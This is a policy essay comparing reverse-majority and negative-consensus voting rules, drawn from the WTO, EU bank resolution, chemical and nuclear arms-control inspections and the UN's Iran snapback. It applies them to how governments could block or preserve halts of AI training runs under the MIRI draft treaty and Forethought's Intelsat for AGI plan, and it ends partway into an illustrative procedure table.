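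Guatemala reportedly dismissed Molina that same month. Another facilitator took over, and members missed their deadline, as Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) recounts. At the next ministerial conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, members spent a day on WTO reform without a meaningful result. Lari-Williams writes in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (2026) that dispute settlement had become a "footnote" there.

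Hopes rose slightly in April, when Brazil's ambassador became chair of the DSB (Kanth 2026, *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage*). In June the EU still said only that reform work should resume "when the conditions are ripe". By the autumn members were holding information sessions, a much earlier stage than negotiating a text. At the session on 27 October, they discussed alternatives to an appeal and making panel reports final.

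Making panel reports final would remove the gap completely, because the DSB would adopt every report by negative consensus and nobody could suspend adoption. But a panel's legal errors would stand. The EU opposes giving up appeals and cites the Inflation Reduction Act case to show why panels need review. As a compromise, Ji proposes letting each government opt out of appeals while the others keep them.

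In late October, Okonjo-Iweala said that reform was moving "much more slowly than we'd like", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). At the November meeting, the US rejected letting the Appellate Body operate while the talks continue, so supporters of the old system cannot restore it first and reform it later.

### Protecting the body behind the ruling

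The US targeted the Appellate Body's funding as well as its membership. In November 2019 it held up the WTO's 2020 and 2021 budget over the body's funding and criticised how the WTO paid the judges (WITA's *With the WTO Appellate Body Becoming Dysfunctional on December 11*). Stewart reports that by June 2020 the WTO had moved the body's support staff to other divisions. Even if governments agreed on seven new judges, they would still have to rebuild the office that helped the judges prepare cases.

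A technical body that recommends AI halts could fail in the same way. Suppose it has five experts, whom governments appoint by consensus, and three must sign any halt recommendation. A government that wants a training run to continue could withhold its consent to new appointments until three posts were empty. The two remaining experts could not send the states a recommendation, so the government would not need seven votes to reject one.

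The body therefore needs default rules for its staff, budget and mandate that keep it working when states don't agree. Experts could stay in office until their successors arrive, or an outside authority could fill any post left vacant for 60 days. The previous year's budget could continue until states agree on a new one, and the mandate could last until a large majority votes to end it. These rules belong in the founding treaty, because the Appellate Body wrote Rule 15 itself and the US treated it as another example of overreach.

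The treaty also needs a default for appeals. If an appeal suspended a halt, as it suspends a WTO ruling, a government could appeal and let the run finish. The treaty could instead keep the halt in force during the appeal and set a deadline after which an undecided appeal fails.

Such protections could also keep an expert who performs badly in place for years if governments cannot agree on a replacement. States would need a realistic way to remove experts and to change the criteria for future halts, for instance by a qualified majority. WTO members could hardly use their power to make corrections, and the US blocked appointments instead.

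## Rules with short deadlines for objection

The EU allows only 24 hours for objections to a plan for a failing bank, because depositors can withdraw their money within days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 12 hours to call off an inspection, because a government can clear a suspected weapons site before inspectors arrive. Other deadlines are longer. EU ministers have ten days to reject a budget fine, and WTO members can take up to two months over a panel report. The UN Security Council gave itself 30 days to stop sanctions on Iran from returning. This deadline kept a Council deadlock, which could otherwise have lasted years, from holding up the sanctions.

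### How the EU deals with a failing bank

The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, handles the failure of large banks in the euro area. An ordinary bankruptcy could interrupt payments and cut customers off from their money. The Board can instead "resolve" the bank, for example by selling it or by making its investors absorb the losses while the branches stay open. Its plan for doing this is called a resolution scheme. Article 18 of the European Union's Regulation 806/2014 sets out the procedure:

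1. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises large banks, finds that a bank is failing or likely to fail.
2. The Board checks that no private rescue or supervisory action would prevent the failure in time, and that resolution is in the public interest. If so, it must adopt a scheme and send it to the Commission immediately.
3. The Commission has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to its discretionary aspects, meaning the choices on which the Board had to use its judgment.
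4. During the first 12 of those hours, the Commission can also propose that the Council object because resolution is not in the public interest. It can make a similar proposal about a material change to the amount the scheme takes from a rescue fund that banks pay into. The Council decides by simple majority before the 24 hours run out.
5. If the Commission objects or the Council changes the amount, the Board has eight hours to amend the scheme. If the Council finds that resolution is not in the public interest, the bank goes into ordinary liquidation under national law.

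The Council votes on an objection only if the Commission proposes one. If the Commission takes all of its 12 hours, governments have 12 left to vote. The Council of the EU's *Decision 2016 228* (2016) therefore provides for a written vote instead of a meeting. Fourteen of the 27 governments must vote to object, so the supporting minority needed to prevent an objection is also 14. The threshold for objecting is much lower than the one for rejecting a budget fine.

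The procedure also does not require the ordinary vote that ministers must hold before a budget fine. The ECB normally makes the finding that starts the procedure, but the Board can tell the ECB that it intends to make the finding itself, and may do so if the ECB has not acted within three calendar days.

### Banco Popular, 6 and 7 June 2017

The Board first used these powers on Banco Popular, a bank with about 1,600 branches in Spain and a balance sheet of €148 billion. The bank had lost €3.5 billion in 2016, largely on property, and was looking for a buyer. In the first days of June 2017 its customers, including Spanish local authorities, withdrew large sums. On Monday 5 June Banco Popular twice asked the Bank of Spain for emergency loans. It received part of the money before the Bank of Spain said it could not provide any more.

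The table shows what happened next. The times of the bid and of the scheme's transmission come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024) and the European Commission's (2017) decision endorsing the scheme. Most of the other times come from *The resolution of Banco Popular* (Mesnard, Margerit and Magnus, 2017), a briefing for the European Parliament that relies partly on press reports.

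| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 June, 15:30 | The bank runs out of cash and notifies the Spanish supervisor |
| By 21:30 | The ECB concludes that the bank is failing or likely to fail |
| Midnight | The deadline for bids passes |
| Wednesday 7 June, 03:12 | Santander, a larger Spanish bank, offers €1 for all the shares |
| 05:13 | The Board sends its scheme to the Commission |
| 06:00 | Santander learns that its offer has succeeded |
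| 07:00 | The parties sign |

The Commission endorsed the scheme the same day, and it took effect immediately, according to a Single Resolution Board press release (2017). Shareholders and holders of the bank's riskiest bonds lost their entire investment. Other bondholders' claims were converted into shares, which went to Santander. Depositors kept all their money, and the bank continued to operate under its new owner.

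The signing came less than two hours after the Board sent its scheme and nine and a half hours after the ECB's finding, before the 24-hour window had run out. This is consistent with Article 18. Once the Commission endorses a scheme without proposing an objection, governments have nothing to vote on, so a quick approval can end the window early.

The authorities could act overnight because they had prepared for weeks. The Board had adopted a resolution plan for the bank in December 2016, and the bank had begun looking for a buyer in April, so potential buyers had already seen its books. On 23 May the Board hired the accounting firm Deloitte to value the bank. On Saturday 3 June it told FROB, the Spanish authority that carries out the Board's decisions, to approach five potential buyers. Two declined, the ECB ruled out a third, and a fourth, BBVA, dropped out on 6 June. Mesnard and colleagues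 infer from the Spanish decision that the Board was already discussing a draft scheme on 3 June.

The preparation left some questions open. The preferred strategy in the 2016 plan was to make investors absorb the losses while the bank stayed independent, but the Board ended up selling it. Deloitte's valuation was also very uncertain, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion and a range from plus €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion.

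The Regulation allows the Board to act on a provisional valuation like this in an emergency, if the valuation includes a buffer for further losses. A full valuation must follow as soon as practicable, and if it is higher than the provisional one, the Board can ask for creditors' claims to be increased. Investors who lose more than they would have in an ordinary insolvency can receive compensation from the rescue fund. A joint AI project could likewise allow its technical body to recommend a halt on provisional evidence, if a fuller assessment had to follow. It would be harder to compensate a government that mainly wanted the model itself.

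Preparing also risks leaks. On 31 May Reuters reported that Elke König, the Board's chair, had warned EU officials that Banco Popular might need to be wound down if it found no buyer. The next day some of the bank's bonds were trading at distressed prices. The bank was already in serious trouble, so it is hard to tell how much the report added to the withdrawals. But according to the Regulation's preamble, news of an examination can itself harm a bank.

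The Commission can review a scheme within hours partly because it already knows the case through its permanent observer, who attends the Board's meetings and has access to all the documents. Without that access, the Commission might have time to do little more than approve the scheme within the 24-hour window.

Investors challenged the sale, but on 1 June 2022 the EU's General Court, which hears such cases first, rejected five sets of claims, according to the press release *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (2022). The Single Resolution Board's *SRB statement on EU Court judgments related to the Banco Popular Español* adds that the court dismissed an action for damages. Euronews (2023) reported a further ruling that Banco Popular's shareholders had a fair hearing on compensation and that Deloitte was not biased.

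### The Court's ruling on responsibility

Two foundations that had invested in Banco Popular sued only the Board. The General Court accepted that they could challenge the scheme but rejected their arguments. The Commission appealed, arguing that the foundations should have sued it instead. On 18 June 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed, holding that the scheme had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it (C-551/22 P).

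The ruling rests on *Meroni v High Authority*, a 1958 judgment under which EU institutions can delegate precisely defined tasks to other bodies, but not broad choices between competing policy aims. Under the same judgment, an institution keeps too little control if its only power is to refuse approval. Resolving a bank involves such broad choices, since it means weighing financial stability, public budgets and shareholders' rights. The Court found Article 18 lawful because the article leaves the final assessment of those choices to the Commission or the Council.

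This makes the bank procedure less automatic than the wording of Article 18 suggests. The Council can let a scheme through by staying silent, but the Commission probably cannot, because the Court called its endorsement "an essential element". Under Article 18, a scheme may enter into force only if neither institution objects within 24 hours, which could be read to mean that silence from both is enough. The Regulation requires the Commission to endorse or object in that time but does not state what happens if it does neither. A bank might then be unable to open while lawyers argued over whether the scheme was in force.

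An EU body might face the same objection if it let a technical panel's recommendations on AI halts take effect just because no one blocked them. A joint AI project with its own treaty would not have to follow *Meroni*. Its governments might still share the Court's concern, since a halt also involves weighing safety against cost and competition, and voters would hold ministers responsible for the result.

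The Single Resolution Board can decide *not* to resolve a failing bank without endorsement from other EU institutions, as the Court confirmed in another ruling, which the Board welcomed. In the *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), a case brought by the Russian bank Sberbank, the Court repeated its view of who is responsible and again treated the Board's scheme as a preparatory step.

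Sberbank's case followed the Board's use of the law in 2022 on two of the bank's Balkan subsidiaries. As of November 2023, that was the most recent use, according to Euronews. The procedure has therefore rarely been tested, and the Banco Popular case did not involve a vote in the Council. EU legislators still seem satisfied with the timetable, since an amending regulation of March 2026 keeps the 24-hour limit while letting the Commission also object to a scheme because of unlawful state aid or use of the rescue fund (Council of the EU, 2026).

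### Inspections that states have 12 hours to stop

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Its members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which routinely inspects sites that governments have declared. Under Article IX, a member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, and the suspected state has no right to refuse.

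The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and to its Executive Council of 41 member states. The director-general checks that the request contains the required information and begins preparing for the inspection. The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, by a three-quarters majority of all its members. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention.

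Three-quarters of 41 is 30.75, so 31 governments must vote to stop the inspection. The supporting minority is

s = 41 − 31 + 1 = 11.

Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state takes part in the vote. If both are on the Executive Council, only 39 members can vote. If blocking the inspection still requires 31 votes, it goes ahead as long as at least nine of those members don't vote to block it.

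Preparations for the inspection continue during the 12 hours, and under Article IX the Council's discussions must not delay them. The director-general must notify the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border, so the objection window can close before they arrive and the vote need not delay the inspection.

The next stage is slower. The host government can negotiate over the boundary of the site and has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. It can also cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to some areas. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the host must start recording vehicles that leave the site, to make it harder to remove evidence. Even so, a government would have more than four days to destroy evidence on the spot.

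#### The nuclear test ban treaty

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, an on-site inspection would need votes in favour from at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members within 96 hours of a request. Diplomats call this a "green light" procedure, and the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention a "red light" procedure.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
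|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 41 | 51 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop an inspection | 30 to approve one |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If nobody votes | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| If two-fifths of members want it and the rest oppose it | It goes ahead | No inspection |

In the last row, 16 members of the chemical weapons council would favour the inspection, and the other 25 would be six votes short of stopping it. On the nuclear council, 20 members would vote in favour, ten fewer than needed to approve the inspection.

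The test ban treaty uses a reversed vote once an inspection is under way. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, 26 of the 51, votes within 72 hours to end it. Governments that distrust inspectors thus have most protection at the start, and must find a majority to stop an inspection that has begun. These rules have never been used because the treaty is not in force. Several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

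#### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, although governments have accused one another of serious violations. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018 and asked the OPCW to help identify the poison, but did not request an inspection in Russia. The United States has also publicly accused Russia of violating the Convention, but has not requested an inspection. In Syria, the OPCW investigated reported chemical attacks through special missions, not challenge inspections.

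The threat of an inspection may deter cheating, but the absence of requests is weak evidence for that, since states that believed others were cheating didn't request inspections either. They had reasons not to. A request must identify the site and explain the concern, which could reveal how the accuser got its information. If the accused state had cleaned the site in time, the inspectors would find nothing, and it could claim that they had cleared it. The accused state could also respond with its own inspection request. The Executive Council can consider making a state that abuses the procedure pay some of the costs.

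The reversed vote does not remove these obstacles, because it only protects a request that a government has already made. Under Article IX, states may request an inspection but don't have to, whereas Article 18 of the EU's bank regulation requires the Board to adopt a scheme when the conditions are met. If a joint AI project relied on member governments to ask for a halt, each might prefer that another make the accusation. A technical body with a duty to report would not have to wait for a government to ask.

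The OPCW has held practice inspections, but the 41 governments on its Executive Council have never had to decide within 12 hours whether a real accusation was frivolous.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK, the US and the EU. In return, the Security Council lifted most UN sanctions through Resolution 2231. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Under the ordinary rule, restoring them would have required a new resolution with nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US). Russia or China could have blocked it alone.

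The negotiators therefore required a vote to continue sanctions relief rather than to end it, a mechanism that became known as snapback. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, a participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. If no member proposed such a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.

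Under this rule a single permanent member could bring sanctions back by vetoing a resolution to continue relief. It had to vote no, because an abstention doesn't count as a veto. The resolution also needed nine of 15 votes, so any seven members could defeat it by not voting in favour. France and the UK could each start the procedure and veto any attempt to stop it. They therefore did not depend on support from other governments, unlike the European Commission when it recommends a fine.

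The rule did not settle who counted as a participant. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger the procedure. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members rejected its claim to be a participant, the Council's president took no action, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

#### The 2025 notification and votes

On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the UK notified the Council that Iran was not keeping to the nuclear deal. They had to act before 18 October, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Sanctions relief stayed in place for 30 days after the notice, which left time to negotiate. The three governments offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran gave inspectors access, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides did not reach an agreement.

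On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, Russia and China proposed to extend the deal and the resolution by six months, and the result was the same. Each proposal fell five votes short, so both would have failed even without a veto. Sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the resolution was due to expire.

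#### Why Russia, China and Iran reject the result

Russia and China argue that the procedure was invalid. According to the United Nations, Russia's representative said at a Council meeting in March 2026 that France, Germany and the UK had lost the right to use it by violating the deal themselves. Both countries also blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal in 2018. They also argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, permanently ending all the restrictions. China's ambassador, quoted in the Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* (2026), said that the Council had finished its work on the Iranian nuclear issue.

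Iran takes the same position, which it set out with Russia and China in a joint letter to the UN after the expiry date, according to the Cameroon Intelligence Report's *Russia, China reject Western push to use UNSC against Iran* (2026), which republished an article from Iranian state media. Western governments reply that the earlier sanctions were already back in force by 18 October, so the expiry of Resolution 2231 could not remove them.

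The argument about expiry depends on the one about validity, because the sanctions outlast Resolution 2231 if the notification was valid. The legal objection is more than dislike of the outcome, because some governments had accepted a similar argument against the United States in 2020, although the United States had left the deal and France, Germany and the UK had not. The resolution gave nobody the power to decide whether a notification was valid. The votes in September 2025 showed that most Council members did not want to continue the sanctions relief, but the votes did not settle the legal dispute.

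Russia and China have been able to hold up enforcement because it still requires ordinary decisions. A committee of Council members is supposed to oversee the sanctions with help from a panel of experts. By September 2026 members still had not agreed on a chair, so the committee could not work. China and Russia had also rejected eight candidates for the panel, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026).

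On 17 September 2026 the Council voted on extending the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The Council had split the same way in March over whether to hold its meeting on Iran. That meeting went ahead because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes.

Russia and China continued to oppose Western efforts to revive the UN's Iran sanctions committee even after the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reported their opposition the day after that vote.

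Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member, with or without the panel. But each government applies them through its own customs officers, banks and courts, and Russia and China have not instructed theirs to treat the sanctions as valid. The American representative told the Council that without the panel it would lose its main source of impartial reporting on violations. A government that ignores the sanctions is therefore less likely to face a public, independent account of what it has done.

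Banco Popular's sale did not depend on this kind of cooperation, because FROB had legal power over the bank's shares and transferred them the same morning, whatever the shareholders thought. With Iran, the reversed vote produced its result on schedule, but states that rejected the result could carry on as before.

### The four rules compared

The test ban treaty's ordinary vote appears in the table for contrast.

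| Rule | Proposer | Votes needed to reject | Window | Interim effect | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bank resolution | Single Resolution Board | The Commission alone, or 14 of 27 governments if the Commission proposes an objection | 24 hours | None, but endorsement can end the window early | Banco Popular in 2017; two Sberbank subsidiaries in 2022 |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member state | 31 of 41 | 12 hours | Preparations continue | Apparently never requested |
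| Nuclear test ban inspection | Any member state | No vote to reject; 30 of 51 must approve | 96 hours | Preparations only | Never used; treaty not in force |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | A participant in the 2015 deal | 9 of 15, with no veto | 30 days | None; sanctions relief continues | Sanctions returned in September 2025; Russia, China and Iran reject this |

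## Who could block a halt under existing AI project proposals

Governments have not yet created a joint AI project, or a technical body with the power to stop a training run. Under two detailed proposals, a single state could block a halt. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would let either the United States or China lift a pause alone. Under a plan from the research organisation Forethought, the United States alone could prevent one. Neither proposal uses a reverse qualified majority or negative consensus.

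*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the US and China would lead a coalition to limit AI development everywhere, possibly for decades. It would not set up a joint AI project. The draft was published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

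Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation. It describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

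### A pause that one government can lift

The MIRI draft limits training runs by total arithmetic operations (FLOP). It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are allowed under supervision. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

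An Executive Council, at first just the US and China, oversees a technical body led by a Director-General. Inspectors from both countries must approve a supervised run in writing at the training site before it starts, and either country's inspectors can refuse. If monitoring then reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, Article IV lets the technical body order a pause, without first holding a Council vote, until it considers the run safe.

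Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, including, on a plain reading, its pause orders. China could then lift a pause on a Chinese run without American consent, and the US could do the same for an American run.

If neither government reacts, the pause stays in force, because the draft sets no expiry date. Silence therefore has the same result as under a reversed rule, but rejection takes only one vote. With two members and one vote needed to reject, the supporting minority is

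s = 2 − 1 + 1 = 2,

so the pause lasts only if both governments refrain from vetoing it. Under negative consensus, rejection would take both votes and one government could keep the pause in force.

| Position of the two governments | Ordinary consensus vote to halt | Pause order with a single veto, as in the MIRI draft | Negative consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | Run continues | Run stays paused | Run stays paused |
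| One wants the run to continue, the other wants a halt | Run continues | Run resumes | Run stays paused |
| Both want the run to continue | Run continues | Run resumes | Run resumes |

No compromise between these last two rules is possible in a two-member council. Any threshold above half requires both votes, so a reverse qualified majority would work exactly like negative consensus.

The draft also sets no deadline for objections, so a government could veto a pause after an hour or after six months. Nor does it specify whether a run can restart as soon as a veto lifts the pause or needs new written approval from both sets of inspectors. If new approval is needed, the US could refuse it, and China's veto would achieve nothing. If not, China's veto would be enough to restart the run, although the US could respond by refusing to approve China's next supervised run. That threat might make China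 more careful about using its veto.

### Urgent changes that last 30 days

The Director-General can change some of the draft's limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. These limits include the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip clusters that governments must monitor and the boundaries of restricted research. An urgent change lasts only 30 days unless the Council approves it, which requires the consent of both governments.

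Suppose a new training technique makes small runs more dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the upper limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A planned run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP becomes illegal the same day. If both governments approve the change within 30 days, the run stays illegal. If either objects or does not act, the old limit returns and the developer can ask for approval again.

The change therefore takes effect quickly but lapses by default, so a government that wants the higher limit back only has to wait a month. It may also be able to end the change sooner with a veto. Article III provides that urgent changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests that a veto cannot end them early, but the article's general veto has no exception for them.

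Under ordinary voting rules, disagreement between states can keep AI development restricted. The treaty itself would ban large training runs, so the ban would stay in place if the Council could not agree to relax it. Scher and colleagues regard this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. A reversed vote is more useful when training is already under way and states would otherwise have to agree to stop it.

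A fixed limit also becomes less strict as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a workshop paper that assumes a similar limit, also predicts that better data and algorithms will keep AI advancing under a cap on computation.

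The MIRI draft restricts research to slow this progress. If that fails, the limits would have to come down, and every lasting reduction would need both governments' consent. A deadlock would gradually allow more capable models, even though the treaty's limits stayed the same.

### Inspections, appointments and the case for vetoes

The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but drops the reversed vote. Under Article X of the draft, the Council must approve an inspection by consensus, and unlike the Convention, the draft does not exclude the suspected state from that decision. The US and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory. If the Council approved an inspection, the host would have to give access within 24 hours, much faster than under the Convention.

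The Council also appoints the Director-General and adopts the budget by consensus. The draft has no default for a vacant post or an overdue budget. The US or China could block the appointment of a new Director-General, much as the US did with Appellate Body judges, and there might then be nobody with authority to make urgent changes.

The case for these vetoes is that neither power would sign without them. Scher and colleagues designed the Council around the two countries that lead AI development and kept it small so that it could change the rules easily. They also argue that the technical body can act quickly because the governments review its decisions afterwards. This is true of a pause order, which takes effect without a meeting.

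A veto might not end the dispute. Article XII lets any member state take "protective actions" against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, with force as a last resort. If China vetoed a pause that the US considered essential, the US might claim a right to stop the run by other means. Making a pause harder to veto could prevent some of these confrontations, if both governments obeyed the pause.

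Negative consensus would create a different problem for two rivals. At the WTO, it works because the winning government wants the ruling to take effect. If the technical body paused a Chinese run, the US would have a similar interest in keeping it paused, even after the danger had passed, because the delay would hold back a competitor. China would expect this and probably reject the rule. In a joint project, a halt would set back every member, so members would have less reason to prolong it.

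The draft allows the Council to grow, and the choice of rule matters more as it does. On a five-member Council, a single government could block a pause if members had individual vetoes, or preserve it under negative consensus. Under a reverse qualified majority of four, two governments would have to support the pause to preserve it. The workshop paper assumes that the NATO states and China sign its agreement. If all 33 governments sat on a council with individual vetoes, a pause would have little chance of lasting.

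A different version of Article IV, on the website If Anyone Builds It, treats the technical agency's silence as approval. If the agency does not respond within 30 days to a report of a planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the run is approved, though the agency can prevent this by giving notice that it needs more time. In the November 2025 draft, the same run cannot start until the American and Chinese inspectors have approved it in writing, so overwork would delay the run instead of letting it through as it would under the website's version.

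### Votes in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan has nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes depend on equity, which the plan divides as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

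Countries are in good standing if they have not trained frontier models without the project's permission or attacked its members. Companies can buy equity, but only countries can vote.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* deliberately gives the US a majority. It assumes, as a footnote explains, that the project needs the US and that the US would not accept less influence. The US would "call the shots day to day", while other countries would gain influence over a few important decisions.

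Forethought uses that phrase in the introduction to its series on international AGI projects, where it argues that limiting other countries' influence in this way makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic.

The original Intelsat worked similarly, with the US holding 60.1% of the votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

Under the AGI plan, most decisions need a simple majority and major decisions need a two-thirds majority. The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model, but not when to halt a training run. A halt would therefore presumably need a simple majority, and the US could adopt or block one alone.

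The plan also has no technical body that could recommend a halt. Its only expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether the project had reached AGI. The gap is notable because Forethought wants the project to have a monopoly partly so that it can slow down or pause for a few months at a time.

Members could fill some of the gap through the project's "responsible scaling policy", safety rules they would adopt by a two-thirds vote. The policy could require a halt whenever a model showed a specified dangerous ability. Members would then have agreed to the halt before the run began, but somebody would still have to judge whether the model had that ability.

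Preventing a model's release is easier than withdrawing the model later. A release needs two thirds of the votes, so the US could block it alone, as could other countries that together held more than a third. Once a model was released, the US could keep it in use by voting against withdrawal, whether withdrawal needed a simple majority or two thirds.

Adding training halts to the list of major decisions would not help. The US could still block a halt with its 52%, and other countries would gain the power to block one too.

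### Who could reject a halt under a reversed vote

If the project had a technical body, its halt recommendations could take effect unless the members rejected them. Under this reversed simple majority, rejection would take more than 50 of the 100 points of equity. The US could reject a halt alone, and the other members, with 48 points, could not reject one without it. The reversal would matter only while the US was undecided or slow to vote.

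A reversed two-thirds vote would change more. Rejection would take 66.67 points, so the US would need another 14.67. The other eight founders have 15 between them. If they held equal shares of 1.875 points and one refused to join, the US and the remaining seven would have 65.125, too few to reject a decision. The US could seek the missing votes from countries that had bought equity later. Otherwise, it could succeed without a founder only if that founder held less than a third of a point, as New Zealand might if the eight divided their equity by the size of their economies.

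If the United States opposed a halt, other countries would need more than 33.33 of their 48 points to keep it in force. The eight founders and the countries in good standing together have only 25 points, so they would need more than eight from later buyers.

These figures assume that every point carries a vote. If companies bought all 23 points on sale, only 77 points would carry votes. The US would have 52 of them, or 67.5%, and could reject a halt alone. It would lose that power if other countries bought more than one of the 23 points, because 52 is exactly two thirds of 78.

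The 10 points for countries in good standing may not carry votes either. Forethought bases votes on equity, but its treaty draft lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would have no such influence.

| Points that carry votes | Total | US share | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52% | 14.67 |
| All except those for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
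| All except those on sale, if companies buy them | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' points only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

Another uncertainty matters even more. Forethought's summary requires major decisions to have the agreement of two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the votes. The treaty draft in the same note leaves out the founders' agreement. Two thirds of nine founders is six, so if the condition applied to rejecting a halt, the supporting minority among the founders would be

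s = 9 − 6 + 1 = 4.

Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands could then keep a halt in force, however little equity they held. The US would need five other founders on its side even if it had more than two thirds of the votes.

Negative consensus would let any one voting member preserve a halt. That member could be China, which Forethought encourages to join as a non-founding member. China would have less to gain from a delay because members would promise not to train models above 10^27 FLOP outside the project without its approval. Even so, a US government that insisted on 52% of the equity would probably not let one small shareholder stop its largest training run.

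| Rule | Who can reject a halt | Who can keep it in force |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed simple majority | The US alone | The US alone |
| Reversed two thirds, 100 points voting | The US with 14.67 more points | The US alone, or others with more than 33.33 points |
| Reversed two thirds, 77 points voting | The US alone | The US alone |
| Reversed two thirds with the founder condition | The US and five other founders, if the rejection also has two thirds of the votes | Any four founders, or members with more than a third of the votes |
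| Negative consensus | All voting members together | Any one voting member |

A reversed two-thirds vote with the founder condition would fit Forethought's idea of giving other countries influence over a few important decisions. The US would keep control of daily work but could not override a halt that four founders supported. The US might still reject this rule, because a long halt could affect the project more than most of the decisions already on the list. The founders would also have to adopt the reversed vote at the start, because amending the treaty is a major decision and the US could block any later attempt to introduce it.

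### Permission that expires

No AI proposal appears to have adopted reverse qualified majority or negative consensus by name, although the literature is large and growing fast, so one may exist. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains the closest idea, which is to build rules into AI training chips that limit what they may do. If the current rules expire before the approving states agree on new ones, the chips can fall back to a stricter "baseline ruleset", which could prohibit frontier development.

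States would then have to agree to continue, as the Security Council had to in order to keep sanctions relief for Iran. If each renewal needed approval from seven of ten states, any four could let the permission lapse, just as any four could keep a halt in force under the reversed rule.

The technical body can recommend a halt on the day it finds a danger, whereas a permission ends on a fixed date. If permissions lasted 30 days, a dangerous run could continue for most of a month after the last renewal. Shorter permissions would reduce that risk but require states to vote more often, and a missed vote could stop a harmless run.

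The paper suggests that a veto over continued development might be desirable because the technology could affect everyone's survival. But it also predicts that major states would reject a system that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely. They could make the same objection to a rule under which halts take effect unless states block them, if a few governments could also prevent a halted run from restarting.

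## How a halt recommendation could take effect unless states reject it

A joint AI project could make its halts quasi-automatic by combining parts of the EU, WTO and arms-control rules. The procedure below is invented for illustration. The project again has ten member governments with one vote each. Any three of the five experts on its technical body can recommend a halt. Rejecting the halt takes seven votes, so any four governments can keep it in force.

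| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
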